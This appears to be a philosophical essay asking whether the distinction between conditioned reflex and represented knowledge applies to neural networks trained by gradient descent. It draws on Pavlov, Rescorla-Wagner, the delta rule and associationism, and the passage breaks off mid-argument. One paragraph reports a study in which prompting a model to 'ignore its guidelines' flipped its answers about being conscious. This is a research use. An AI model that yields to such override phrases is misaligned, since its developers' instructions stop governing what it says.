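# Does the Difference Between Reflex and Knowledge Apply to Networks Trained by Gradient Descent?

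## What is meant by a reflex, by knowledge and by training with gradient descent

A conditioned reflex is a response that a stimulus triggers because past training has linked the two. Psychologists and philosophers contrast it with behaviour that draws on knowledge, which is something an animal or person has stored about the world and can use in many ways. A dog that drools at the tick of a metronome shows a conditioned reflex, but a visitor who hears the same metronome and works out that an experiment has begun is using knowledge. The distinction is harder to draw for artificial neural networks, the programs behind present-day chatbots, because one kind of training, gradient descent, shaped everything they do. Some people conclude that all the networks' outputs are conditioned responses and that there is no real difference between reflex and knowledge in them.

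Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of France and gets "Paris", then asks whether it has feelings and gets "I have no feelings". If "Paris" is a reflex, the wording of the question triggered it through a link that training strengthened, without the use of any stored information about France. If "Paris" expresses knowledge, the network has some internal state about France and its capital, which should also help with other tasks, such as planning a trip to the French parliament or spotting the mistake in a sentence that puts the Louvre in Lyon. "I have no feelings" is harder to classify because it is about the system that produces it. It might be a stock phrase, or it might draw on stored information about chatbots in general or on information about the network's own internal state.

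### Conditioning in dogs and cats

The idea of a conditioned reflex comes from the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov. His *Conditioned Reflexes* (1927) describes dogs whose salivary duct he had surgically redirected to the outside of the face to measure their saliva drop by drop. Food placed in a dog's mouth made it salivate within one or two seconds. Pavlov called this inborn reaction an unconditioned reflex. The sound of a metronome has no such effect on an untrained dog. But after the metronome had sounded several times, each time followed at once by food, the dog began to salivate nine seconds after the sound alone, and eleven drops fell within 45 seconds. The dog also turned towards the place where food usually appeared and licked its lips.

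The order of events affects whether a conditioned reflex forms. One of Pavlov's colleagues put acid into a dog's mouth and presented the smell of vanillin 5 to 10 seconds later. After 427 pairings, the smell still did not trigger salivation. When another smell came before the acid, 20 pairings were enough.

Pavlov defined a reflex as a necessary reaction to a definite stimulus under definite conditions, and he argued that learned reflexes fit this definition just as well as inborn ones. He wrote that the two differ only in their "mode of formation". He compared an inborn reflex to a private telephone line, which is always connected, and a learned reflex to a call through an exchange, where someone must first make the connection. He extended this account beyond salivation to education, habits and training, which he considered nothing more than new nervous connections.

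Pavlov's procedure attaches an old response to a new stimulus. It does not explain how an animal comes to do something new, and the American psychologist Edward Thorndike took up that problem. He shut hungry cats in boxes, with food outside, that opened when the cat pulled a loop, turned a button or pressed a lever. A cat would claw, bite and squeeze until it hit the release by accident. Over repeated trials the useless movements dropped out. One cat needed 160 seconds to escape on its first trial and 7 seconds on its twenty-fourth. Another box had no release inside, and Thorndike opened the door whenever the cat licked itself. The cats learned that too, although the lick gradually shrank to a quick turn of the head.

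Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, summed up such results in two laws. Under the Law of Effect, a response becomes more firmly connected with the situation when satisfaction closely follows it, and less firmly connected when discomfort follows. Under the Law of Exercise, repetition strengthens the connection. Psychologists now use the term operant conditioning, or reinforcement, for learning from consequences.

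In Thorndike's theory, the food strengthens the bond between the box and the clawing, but the bond joins only a situation and a movement. A cat with only this bond has stored nothing about food or how latches work. Thorndike still held that his two laws "account for all learning", explicitly including inference. So the idea that a single learning mechanism leaves no separate place for reasoning is decades older than the neural networks people now apply it to.

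### Learning facts, and what it takes to represent one

The rival view is that animals learn facts about their surroundings which they can later use in new ways. Edward Tolman, who ran rats through mazes at Berkeley, held that they build something like a map. A rat that has learned that food lies at the north end of a maze can turn left from the usual entrance and right from the opposite side, and it may not move at all if it has just eaten. A bare link between "usual entrance" and "turn left" can guide the rat only at that entrance.

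The two kinds of structure also differ in whether they can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* illustrates this with a link between the concepts *green* and *toucan*. The link means only that when one concept becomes active in someone's mind, the other tends to follow. It cannot be true or false, because it attributes no colour to any bird. But the thought that a particular toucan is green is false if the bird is black.

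Philosophers use the word "representation" in many senses, some of them demanding. A minimal sense is enough here. An internal state represents something if it stands for that thing, can be wrong about it, and helps produce behaviour because of what it stands for. The second condition excludes mere effects. Rain wets a pavement, but a pavement wet from a hose does not misrepresent the weather. The third condition excludes traces that nothing uses. An engineer might be able to work out the temperature of a kitchen from the hum of the fridge, but no part of the fridge uses the hum for that purpose.

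"Represented knowledge", the term that matters for neural networks, covers any internal state that stands for something, can be right or wrong about it, and can guide many different behaviours. It doesn't require consciousness or a sentence written in the head. It also doesn't have to be true, whereas philosophers usually reserve "knowledge" for beliefs that are true and well supported. If a network stored Lyon as the capital of France and planned journeys accordingly, it would be wrong, but what it had stored would count as represented knowledge.

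The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein proposed a stricter test for calling a network's internal state a belief, and Kaiser and Enderby (2026) adopt its four conditions in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*. The state should be accurate where one would expect the model to have true beliefs, stay consistent when someone rephrases the question, work across different subjects, and guide the model's outputs.

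### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. For example, GPT-4's software splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". To write a sentence, a program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe the first phase of training, which consists of next-token prediction on a huge collection of text. The network starts with random *weights*, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, so its first predictions are no better than chance. Suppose a training text contains "The capital of France is Paris". The network receives the first five words and assigns some probability $p$ to "Paris". The training program then computes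 the *loss*, a measure of error:

$$L = -\ln p$$

If $p$ is 0.02, the loss is about 3.9. If $p$ is 0.9, it is about 0.1. The program next works out, for every weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The list of these values is the gradient, and each weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

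Here $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. This procedure is called gradient descent, and according to Millière and Buckner, training repeats it over billions of steps. The network uses the same weights for all texts, so a step that makes "Paris" more probable here also changes, usually very slightly, what the network does with sentences about chemistry or cricket. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, not on how the network arrived at it.

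In this phase, the training text supplies the right answer every time, so the network doesn't try an act and then receive a reward the way the animals in Thorndike's boxes did.

After this first phase, a model continues text but is not yet a chatbot, and it may well follow a question with another question. Developers therefore *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on narrower material. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, follows this process in OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers have published the intermediate stages. One stage, supervised fine-tuning, continues next-token prediction on curated dialogues in which an assistant answers a user well. It uses about 0.65 billion tokens, compared with some 4 trillion in the first phase.

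Developers also train on reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative answers from the model, and developers use the rankings to train a second network to predict which answers people would prefer. The language model then generates answers, the second network scores them, and training shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. A simpler method, direct preference optimization, trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate scoring network. Training on reward closely resembles the Law of Effect, because responses that score well become more likely to recur. The resemblance is imperfect because Thorndike's bond joins a situation to a response (though he allowed it to carry over to similar situations), while a training step changes weights that affect a vast range of responses.

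Fine-tuning is a large part of why language models say "I have no feelings." Šekrst found the close variant "I don't have feelings" 2 to 3 times per billion tokens in two large pretraining collections, and about 175 to 200 times per billion in the fine-tuning data. She also gave the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model the opening "As an AI language model, I don't have" and measured the probability that the next word would be "feelings", which was 0.0013 before supervised fine-tuning and 0.2461 after. Preference training barely changed that probability, but it cut the share of answers in which the model claimed to be conscious when asked directly from 25.2 to 12.4 percent.

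These measurements come from a small model. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) ranks 115 models by how often they deny having experiences. It claims more broadly that the major laboratories train models to make these denials, and it objects to the practice. But the practice isn't universal. Šekrst points out that Anthropic, in its published constitution, asks its models for uncertainty about consciousness rather than denial or assertion.

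### Weights and activations

Gradient descent changes a network's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. When a user sends a message, the network uses its weights to compute temporary internal values from the message, called *activations*. Two people using the same model share its weights, but different messages produce different activations. In Pavlov's dog, the weights correspond roughly to the connection that training formed, and the activations to the nervous impulse that travels along it when the metronome sounds.

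The difference matters because a network can adjust to new information without any change in its weights. Millière and Buckner give the example of a prompt with a few English sentences and their French translations, followed by a new English sentence, which the model then translates. Researchers call this in-context learning. Or suppose a user pastes in the first chapter of an unpublished novel in which the French government has moved to Lyon, and then asks for the capital in the story. A model that outputs "Lyon" uses its trained weights to read the chapter, but it got the fact from the prompt. Calling that answer "trained" is correct about the weights but leaves out where the information came from.

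Researchers also look for internal states in activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads information from them. Kaiser and Enderby trained probes on eight models of 0.6 to 120 billion parameters, using questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. For part of this training, they instructed the models to always answer "Yes" or always answer "No", so that a probe could not succeed merely by predicting the next word. When they then applied the probes to questions about sentience, the models consistently denied being sentient, and the probes gave no clear sign that these denials differed from what the models internally treated as true. A probe alone shows only that information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers make a *causal intervention*, changing the activations to see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

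### Two separate questions

The distinction between reflex and knowledge applies to trained networks if some of their outputs could come from bare links between stimulus and response while others draw on represented knowledge. Whether the distinction applies is a separate question from which side of it a given output falls on. Someone who claims that every output is a conditioned response is answering the second question, and giving the same answer for every output. That claim is informative only if "conditioned" excludes something. Someone who claims that "reflex" and "knowledge" mark no difference in a network is denying that the distinction applies.

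The evidence so far bears on whether a model's statement "I have no feelings" is reflex or knowledge. Šekrst asked the finished OLMo 2 model "Are you conscious?" 25 times, and it said no 23 times. When the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said it was conscious 19 times out of 25. Because the answer changed with the framing, it looks like a response to wording. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) provides similar evidence about a model's reports of an artificially induced "pain state", a label that does not establish that the model felt anything. The state changed the model's behaviour and remained readable from its activations, but the model's reports of it hardly exceeded those in matched controls; the one excess was 2.2 percentage points.

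Kaiser and Enderby's results allow another reading. Their models denied that they or language models in general are sentient, but attributed sentience to humans. We would expect this pattern if the denial drew on stored information about language models, much as the answer "Paris" may draw on stored information about France. The denial could then express represented knowledge, true or false, without the model inspecting its own states. The studies used different models and questions, so both readings may be right about different systems.

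Finding out whether "I have no feelings" is a reflex would not tell us whether "Paris" is one. If tests showed that "I have no feelings" is a reflex, that would even support applying the distinction to networks, provided that some other output could have passed the same tests.

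## The argument that every network output is a trained association

According to the uniform-training argument, no output of a trained network could count as knowledge rather than reflex, because gradient descent produced every output in the same way. The argument has four premises and reaches its conclusion in two stages:

1. Every output of a trained network depends on the input and the weights.
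2. Gradient descent set the weights by reinforcing outputs that lowered the loss.
3. A disposition that such reinforcement produces is a conditioned response. *So every output of a trained network is a conditioned response.*
4. A distinction with everything on one side marks no difference. *So "conditioned" and "represented" mark no difference in a trained network.*

If the argument is sound, there is no point in asking whether a network produces "Paris" and "I have no feelings" in different ways, because the same weights produce both and the same training procedure set those weights.

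Philosophers and psychologists debated a similar idea in the 1980s, when connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with artificial neural networks, became a major theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind* recounts that both supporters and opponents treated connectionism as a new version of associationism, the old view that thinking consists of links formed by past experience, though the opponents meant this as a criticism.

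Premise 1 is close to a truism. A network's output also depends on its architecture (the fixed plan by which its units connect) and on the random draw a program uses to pick each token, but neither affects the argument much. However, we learn very little from the premise. A pocket calculator's display depends entirely on the keys pressed and the circuits inside, but we can't tell from this whether the calculator works out 7 × 8 or looks it up in a stored table. A person's answers likewise depend on the question and on a brain shaped by past experience.

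The phrase "reinforcing outputs" in premise 2 describes training on reward well enough, but next-token prediction supplies the right answer instead of rewarding attempts. Pavlov's procedure, known as classical conditioning, is a better model for this phase than Thorndike's. *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning* (Sutton and Barto, 1987) compares a signal such as Pavlov's metronome to a network's input, and the food that follows it to a specification of the desired response. In the same way, the training text specifies "Paris" after "The capital of France is". Premise 2 is acceptable if "reinforcement" includes classical conditioning.

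### A learning rule for rats and networks

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and the best support for that premise is mathematical. It comes from a puzzle about conditioning that psychologists met in the 1960s. Leon Kamin found that two events can regularly occur together without becoming linked, contrary to the simplest view, on which each pairing strengthens an association. In his experiments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, rats first learned that a light predicted a shock. Kamin then added a sound, so that both light and sound came before every shock. When the rats later heard the sound alone, they showed no sign of having learned that it predicted anything. Psychologists call this effect blocking.

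Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained blocking in 1972 by proposing that animals learn only when an outcome differs from what they expected. In their model, the link between stimulus $i$ and the outcome has a strength $V_i$, which changes on each trial by

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i \beta \left(\lambda - \sum_{j} V_j\right)$$

The sum covers all the stimuli present on that trial and amounts to the animal's prediction. The value $\lambda$ is the highest strength that the outcome can support, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta$ set how fast the animal learns about this stimulus and this outcome. The strength of an absent stimulus does not change.

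Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and the product $\alpha_i\beta$ is 0.2 for both light and sound. The first pairing of light and shock raises the strength of the light from 0 to 0.2. The second adds 0.2 × 0.8, bringing it to 0.36. After twenty pairings it has reached 0.99, and the rat almost fully expects the shock. If the experimenter now adds the sound, the error in the brackets is about 0.01, so the sound gains about 0.002 on its first trial. Without the earlier training on the light, it would have gained 0.2.

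Two engineers, Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, had already published nearly the same formula in 1960 as a way of training simple networks. In a single-layer network, every input connects directly to the output, and the output is the weighted sum $y = \sum_j w_j x_j$. Let $t$ be the target and let the loss be half the squared error:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(t - y)^2$$

The slope of this loss with respect to the weight $w_i$ is $-(t-y)x_i$, so a step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the weight by

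$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(t - y)\,x_i$$

This is the delta rule. It becomes the Rescorla-Wagner rule when $x_i$ is 1 for a stimulus that is present and 0 for one that is absent, the target $t$ is $\lambda$, and $\eta$ is $\alpha_i\beta$. According to the documentation of pyndl, a software package for simulating this kind of learning, the two rules are exactly the same if all stimuli share one learning rate, the output is the plain weighted sum, and the network has a single layer. Rescorla called the delta rule "virtually identical" to his and Wagner's model in a 1988 paper quoted in Rothschild's *The New Associationism* (2026).

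If a rat's fear of the light is a conditioned response because this rule produced it, then the output that the same rule produces in a single-layer network seems to be a conditioned response too. This argument is much stronger than a loose comparison between networks and dogs.

Rothschild argues that learning from corrected errors by gradient descent is central to a wide range of modern AI, not only language models. Image generators learn to predict the noise that developers have added to a picture, and can then produce a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it bit by bit. A chess program finds out only at the end of a game whether it has won, but developers can still train it to predict how promising each position is, using its own later predictions as targets. Rothschild takes this as support for two themes of associationist psychology, that one basic mechanism operates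 across many kinds of task and that it works through small corrections.

Yet the shared formula covers only part of what psychologists know about conditioning. Sutton and Barto point out that the Rescorla-Wagner rule treats each trial as a single unit, so it makes no prediction about the interval between a stimulus and what follows. It therefore can't explain why Pavlov's colleague failed to condition a response to a smell that came after the acid. Sutton and Barto proposed a rule that compares predictions from one moment to the next, and developers later used this kind of rule for games. Even in the simplest case, Dawson finds in *Connectionism and Classical Conditioning* that the Rescorla-Wagner model and the perceptron, an early type of network, can make different predictions about conditioning experiments although they are formally equivalent. He attributes this to differences in the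 algorithms.

### What happens with a second layer

The networks behind chatbots have many layers, and the exact match between the two rules ends with the second. A very small example is enough to show why. Let two stimuli, $x_1$ and $x_2$, feed into a single hidden unit $h$, which in turn feeds the output $y$:

$$h = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2, \qquad y = v h$$

All three weights start at 0.5. We train the network on the first stimulus alone, so the input is (1, 0), with a target of 1, the same loss as before and a step size of 0.4. The hidden unit has the value 0.5 and the output is 0.25, which leaves an error of 0.75. Gradient descent now changes the weights as follows:

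$$\Delta v = \eta\,(t-y)\,h = 0.4 \times 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.15$$

$$\Delta w_1 = \eta\,(t-y)\,v\,x_1 = 0.4 \times 0.75 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.15$$

$$\Delta w_2 = \eta\,(t-y)\,v\,x_2 = 0$$

So $v$ and $w_1$ rise to 0.65, while $w_2$ stays at 0.5. If we now present the second stimulus alone, the output is 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.325, up from 0.25 before the training step. The response to the second stimulus has grown by 30 percent, even though the network was never trained on it.

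For comparison, take a single-layer network that also starts with an output of 0.25 to each stimulus, and give it the same training step.

| Output to | Before training | After one step, single layer | After one step, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stimulus (trained) | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.4225 |
| Second stimulus (never presented) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.325 |

If we keep training the two-layer network on the first stimulus, $v$ and $w_1$ both approach 1, and the output to the second stimulus approaches 0.5, twice its starting value. The direction of the change depends on the sign of $w_2$, the weight from the second stimulus to the hidden unit. If $w_2$ had started at −0.5, the same training step would have moved the output to the second stimulus from −0.25 to −0.325. If $w_2$ had started at zero, that output would have stayed at zero.

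The Rescorla-Wagner rule does not allow any of this, because an absent stimulus keeps its strength. The last layer of a language model still changes by something very like the delta rule, as a defender of the argument can point out. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.02, the error for that token is 0.98, and each connection to it changes in proportion to this error and to the activation at the other end. But the earlier layers compute those activations from the text, and training changes how they do it, so the activations are not stimuli in Pavlov's sense. For a large network, then, premise 3 rests on a close analogy with conditioning.

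Still, the example doesn't show that a two-layer network knows anything. Conditioning theorists have always accepted that responses spread to similar stimuli, which psychologists call stimulus generalisation. A dog that has learned to salivate at one tone will also salivate at similar tones. In John Pearce's 1987 theory, animals represent the whole combination of stimuli they meet, and a response carries over to other combinations in proportion to their similarity. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) share no active element, so they aren't similar as inputs. But they had the same effect on $h$ when training began, and a conditioning theorist could say that this is the similarity that counts.

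Suppose we label the first input "robin", the second "sparrow" and the output "can fly". Nothing in the example justifies saying that $h$ stands for birds, or that the network has applied a lesson about robins to birds in general. Represented knowledge must guide many different behaviours, and the hidden unit $h$ affects only one output. We would have more reason to talk of knowledge if $h$ also helped to produce answers about eggs and feathers.

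### Four meanings of "association"

Even if gradient descent is a form of conditioning, its products need not be conditioned responses. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on associationism, Eric Mandelbaum and Raphaël Millière explain that the word covers four theories, any of which could be true without the others.

As a theory of *learning*, associationism holds that creatures acquire what they know and do by linking things that go together in their experience. As a theory of *mental structure*, it holds that they end up with a stock of bare links, such as the one between *salt* and *pepper*. As a theory of *transitions*, it holds that one thought leads to the next because concepts in them are linked. Mandelbaum and Millière imagine someone who goes from thinking that a coffee shop is cold to thinking that Russia should annex Idaho, merely because that person links *Idaho*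 and *cold*. As a theory of *implementation*, it holds that the underlying machinery consists of simple units with connections of varying strength.

The uniform-training argument draws a conclusion about a network's structure and transitions from a premise about how it learned. The premise is that the network was trained by gradient descent, and the conclusion is that its answer "Paris" is a reflex, meaning that a bare link leads from the question to the answer. This inference is valid only if associative learning always produces bare links, and Mandelbaum and Millière see no reason in principle why it should. They describe a child whose father makes dinner every time he comes home. The same experience could lead the child to link the thought that daddy is home with the concept of dinner, or to learn that *if* daddy is home, dinner will come soon. The second result is a thought that can be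 true or false, and the child can reason with it.

The reverse can also happen, with an inference turning into a mere association. Suppose someone reasons that the library closes on Sundays, that today is Sunday, and that the library must therefore be closed. After a few years of this, the thought of Sunday may bring up the thought of a closed library without any reasoning. So we cannot determine how a thought comes about today from how the person first acquired it.

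The argument also gains some plausibility from how neural networks are implemented, because the weighted connections between units in a diagram are easy to mistake for associations between ideas. But a single unit need not stand for any idea, and such a network can carry out the operations of an ordinary computer program. Many philosophers and psychologists who believe that thinking consists of applying rules to symbols also believe that the brain is an associative network that runs those rules.

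Rescorla helped to write the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which gives premise 3 its best support, but in his 1988 paper he rejected the picture of conditioning as a reflex becoming attached to a new stimulus. He wrote that this notion "clearly will not do". He held that conditioned animals learn relations among events, which they represent in complex ways and can express in various kinds of behaviour. If he was right about rats, even the Rescorla-Wagner rule does not produce only reflexes in the sense that matters here.

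Rothschild reaches a similar conclusion about AI. He separates the slow adjustment of weights during training from the fast processing a finished network does when someone uses it. He accepts that training is largely associationist but claims that what it produces "is not itself associationist". As evidence, he cites the way language models work through problems step by step, which he thinks looks much more like reasoning than conditioning.

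This shows that premise 3 needs its own argument, but not that it is false of any particular output. Rothschild relies mainly on what the systems can do, but a fluent chain of reasoning might come partly from memorised examples. He also writes that deep networks do not recover Newton's laws even after training on plenty of data from physical systems that obey them. So gradient descent doesn't reliably turn good data into the knowledge that would explain that data, and finding out what it has produced requires examining the particular case.

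### What wired the system and what sets it off

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the American philosopher Fred Dretske separated the *triggering cause* of a piece of behaviour from its *structuring cause*, a distinction that helps to locate the mistake. When a room gets cold and a thermostat turns on the heating, the fall in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever set up the thermostat so that a fall in temperature turns on the heating, such as an electrician connecting it to the boiler. Either may be the right answer to why the heating came on, depending on what the person asking wants to know.

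When a chatbot answers "Paris", the user's question is the triggering cause, and training is the structuring cause. The uniform-training argument is about the structuring cause, but the distinction between reflex and knowledge concerns the mechanism that training left in place between the question and the answer. An electrician can use the same tools to install a simple switch in one room and a programmable controller in the next. We can't work out which device is in which room from knowing who installed them and with what tools.

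Dretske himself thought that learning through reward could create representations. Suppose a state in a rat's brain occurs when a light is on, and pressing a lever brings food only while the light is on. Reward will tend to connect that brain state to the movement of pressing. On Dretske's theory, the state gains control of the movement *because* it indicates the light, and this gives it the function of indicating the light. If the state later occurs in the dark, the rat is misrepresenting the light as on. Philosophers dispute this theory, and a state that controls only lever-pressing is too narrow to count as represented knowledge. But the theory is coherent, so there is no contradiction in saying that reinforcement produced a state and that the state represents something.

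Millière and Buckner describe a related error, which they call the Redescription Fallacy. People commit it when they argue that a system can't have some mental capacity merely because its workings can be described in less flattering terms. For example, they may say that a language model can't reason because it only does linear algebra or predicts the next token. Millière and Buckner reply that one could equally argue that a piano can't produce harmony because it is just hammers striking strings, or that a brain can't think because it is just firing neurons. The claim that a network only gives conditioned responses is slightly different, because it describes the system by its history rather than its parts. But the reasoning has the same gap, since one true description of a system doesn't rule out another of a different kind.

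Millière and Buckner allow that an argument from a deflating description is valid if it comes with evidence that a system of that description could not have the capacity in question. The single-layer network above is an example. Suppose we want its output to be 1 when either stimulus appears alone and 0 when both appear together. Because the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, both weights must be 1 to get the two single cases right, and the output for the pair is then 2. So "it only adds up weighted inputs" proves that no amount of training can teach this network the task.

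A hidden layer removes the limit if its units respond only above a threshold. One unit can switch on when at least one stimulus is present, and another when both are. Subtracting the second unit's output from the first's gives the right answer in all three cases. Gradient descent can still train networks of this general type if smooth units replace the sharp thresholds. Showing that conditioning can't produce represented knowledge would require a comparably strong proof or experiment, not just the fact that gradient descent set the weights.

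### Whether an empty category is a meaningless one

Premise 4 fails even if we grant the earlier premises. A distinction is meaningful if something would settle which side a case belongs on, even when every actual case falls on the same side. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and no one has had it since. The distinction between people who have smallpox and people who don't is still meaningful, because doctors know what would count as a case and would recognise one. By contrast, if someone sorted the prime numbers into cheerful and gloomy ones but couldn't say what made a number either, the distinction would be meaningless, even with plenty of numbers on both sides.

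If every output of every network were a reflex, no network would have represented knowledge, just as no person now has smallpox. That would be a substantial discovery about how networks work, but the second stage of the argument contradicts it.

Premise 3 is true by definition if "conditioned response" means any disposition that training produced, whatever the mechanism. It follows that all the outputs of a trained network are conditioned responses. But in this broad sense, "conditioned" is no longer the opposite of "represented". A child who learns that dinner follows daddy's arrival has both a conditioned response and a piece of knowledge. Similarly, some of a network's outputs could express knowledge even if all of them are conditioned. In the narrow sense, a conditioned response makes no use of stored information about its subject. The conclusion that "Paris" is a reflex requires this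 narrow sense, but the history of training establishes only that the output is conditioned in the broad sense.

The distinction between reflex and knowledge would be useful even if every network output were a reflex in the narrow sense. It could not sort those outputs, but it would still be useful for comparing networks with people or other machines, and for noticing if a new kind of network turned out differently. Millière and Buckner suggest a more productive role for the sceptical view, which is to treat the idea that a language model merely retrieves stored answers as a starting assumption. They take this approach from psychologists who study animals, who traditionally begin with a modest explanation, such as a reflex or simple operant conditioning, and give it up only when the evidence rules it out. A starting assumption like this is worth having only if some result could overturn it,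 for instance a response that changes when the system receives a reason and no further conditioning.

A more promising objection to the distinction doesn't require every output to be on one side. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several researchers on animal minds have grown dissatisfied with asking whether a process is associative or cognitive. Buckner has suggested that associative models describe what happens at the level of neurons, while Mike Dacey thinks they describe processes at a more abstract level than cognitive models do. On either proposal, an associative model and a cognitive model could both be correct about the same process. "Paris" might then come from both weighted links and stored information about France, and it would be a mistake to insist on only one. According to the same article, whether mental processes fall into two groups that deserve separate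 names is still an empirical question. We would answer it for networks by comparing the mechanisms behind different outputs, but if we accepted premise 4, we would skip that comparison.

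## Whether a network's behaviour can be changed only by conditioning

A good reason can change an opinion that someone reached by inference, but a conditioned response usually persists whatever reasons the person has, and it changes only through more conditioning. This suggests classifying a language model's outputs by what can change them now rather than by how the model first acquired them. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, take this approach and conclude that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association.

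Their claim is conditional on an assumption they don't defend, that language models have mental states that represent the world. They ask what kind of step leads from one such state to the next. The step might rely only on a stored link, or it might be an inference, which depends on the content or structure of the first state. They don't argue from the network's weighted connections, which leave this question open.

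Unlike the uniform-training argument, this position depends on the distinction being meaningful. Gottlieb and colleagues classify all of a language model's thinking as associative, but they base this on a test that could have given a different result. They also allow that association might connect thoughts as complex as whole sentences. So even if they are right, a model might have represented knowledge and move between pieces of it only by association.

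### Why bad reasoning still counts as thinking

Gottlieb and colleagues are responding to an argument by Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.

*So language models do not think.*

In this argument, a thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if the premises entail or support the conclusion. According to Gottlieb and colleagues, Stoljar and Zhang base the second premise on the idea that a model's own premises would all concern statistical patterns among words, and that such patterns don't support conclusions about the world. On this view, the fact that "Paris" often follows "The capital of France is" would be evidence only about sentences. That seems too strong, because people who write about France usually know its capital, so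 the pattern in their sentences is decent evidence of what the capital is.

Gottlieb and colleagues attack the first premise instead. Stoljar and Zhang defend it by imagining a creature whose beliefs never support one another. They think we should say that this creature doesn't think at all, rather than that it thinks extremely irrationally. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that irrationality consists in making incorrect inferences, which are still inferences, so an irrational model would be a thinker. A maths teacher who finds a faulty step in a pupil's answer, for example, doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference.

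They check this reply against three theories of inference. The philosopher Paul Boghossian holds that people who infer something must *take* their premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of this, a requirement known as the taking condition. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, he describes the most explicit case, in which someone considers a proposition they believe, wonders what else it gives them reason to believe, notices that a second proposition follows, and judges that it is true too. A person can be wrong about what follows and still have made an inference.

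Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, want a theory that also covers quick, unconscious inferences. They define a *bare inferential transition* as a step from one state to another that meets three conditions:

- Both states consist of parts that combine like the words in a sentence.
- The step follows a rule that is part of the system's architecture, and the rule applies because of how the two states are put together.
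- No other factor causes the step.

For example, one rule leads from the thought that Bertha is a brown cow to the thought that Bertha is a cow. The same rule would lead from "red car" to "car", whatever the thinker knows about cows or cars. The thinker needn't have any belief about the rule, and the rule may even be a bad one.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment that separates such steps from association. People read a sentence of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds. The experimenters then flashed "p" for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice, and this made "q" easier to process. Flashing "q" instead did not make "p" easier to process, although the sentence had brought both ideas to mind. A simple link between the two ideas would not explain why only the logically valid step had an effect.

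The third theory, by Cameron Buckner, draws no sharp line between inference and association. Some lions have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed can't kick them, and they attack when a new scene looks similar enough to earlier ones. Buckner counts this as inference by similarity. On his theory too, a lioness that misjudges the depth of the sand has made a bad inference.

One could apply these theories to a language model by examining its internal states. Gottlieb and colleagues mention evidence that the networks behind chatbots make only limited use of sentence-like structure, which would count against bare inferential transitions. But they don't rely on this evidence, since even sentence-like states could follow one another by association. They look for a behavioural test instead.

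### What reasons can and can't change

The test comes from an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian dish of dried fish treated with lye, and then vomits. From then on, the smell of lutefisk makes them feel sick, even after they learn that poison on the fish had made them vomit. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum give an opposite example. If you found out that bananas are really red and that an elaborate prank had fooled you, you would stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana.

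Psychologists recognise two ways to weaken an association. In *extinction*, the stimulus appears repeatedly without what it used to predict, such as a bell without food. In *counterconditioning*, the stimulus appears with something of opposite value. Someone who likes ducks might come to dislike them after several unpleasant encounters. Gottlieb and colleagues don't think "value" here requires feelings, only that something encourages or discourages a behaviour.

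Their argument has two premises:

- **A1.** If only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a step between two mental states, and rational intervention can't, that step is probably associative.
- **A2.** Only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change the steps between a language model's mental states, and rational intervention can't.

It follows that these steps are probably associative. The word "directly" excludes interventions such as brain damage, which would disrupt inferences and associations alike.

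Research on people gives some support to A1, because the test has led psychologists to reconsider states they had long classified as associations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most social psychologists treat *implicit attitudes*, which they measure indirectly rather than by asking, as associations. In one set of studies, people read about a man who broke into a building and seemed to ransack it. When they learned that he had been rescuing people from a fire, their implicit attitude towards him changed at once from negative to positive. This suggests that the attitude was not a bare association, since extinction would be expected to change an association only gradually, and here a single piece of information was enough.

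### Four ways to change a language model

Gottlieb and colleagues defend A2 by considering four ways of changing a model's behaviour and arguing that none is a rational intervention.

One way to change a network's behaviour is to continue the first phase of training on more text. Gottlieb and colleagues imagine a model whose only training text was "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", so that it always continues "sleep" with "furiously". If developers then train it on the whole of Wikipedia, where "furiously" rarely follows "sleep", the model will gradually start to output "peacefully" instead. They classify this as extinction, because "sleep" keeps appearing without "furiously".

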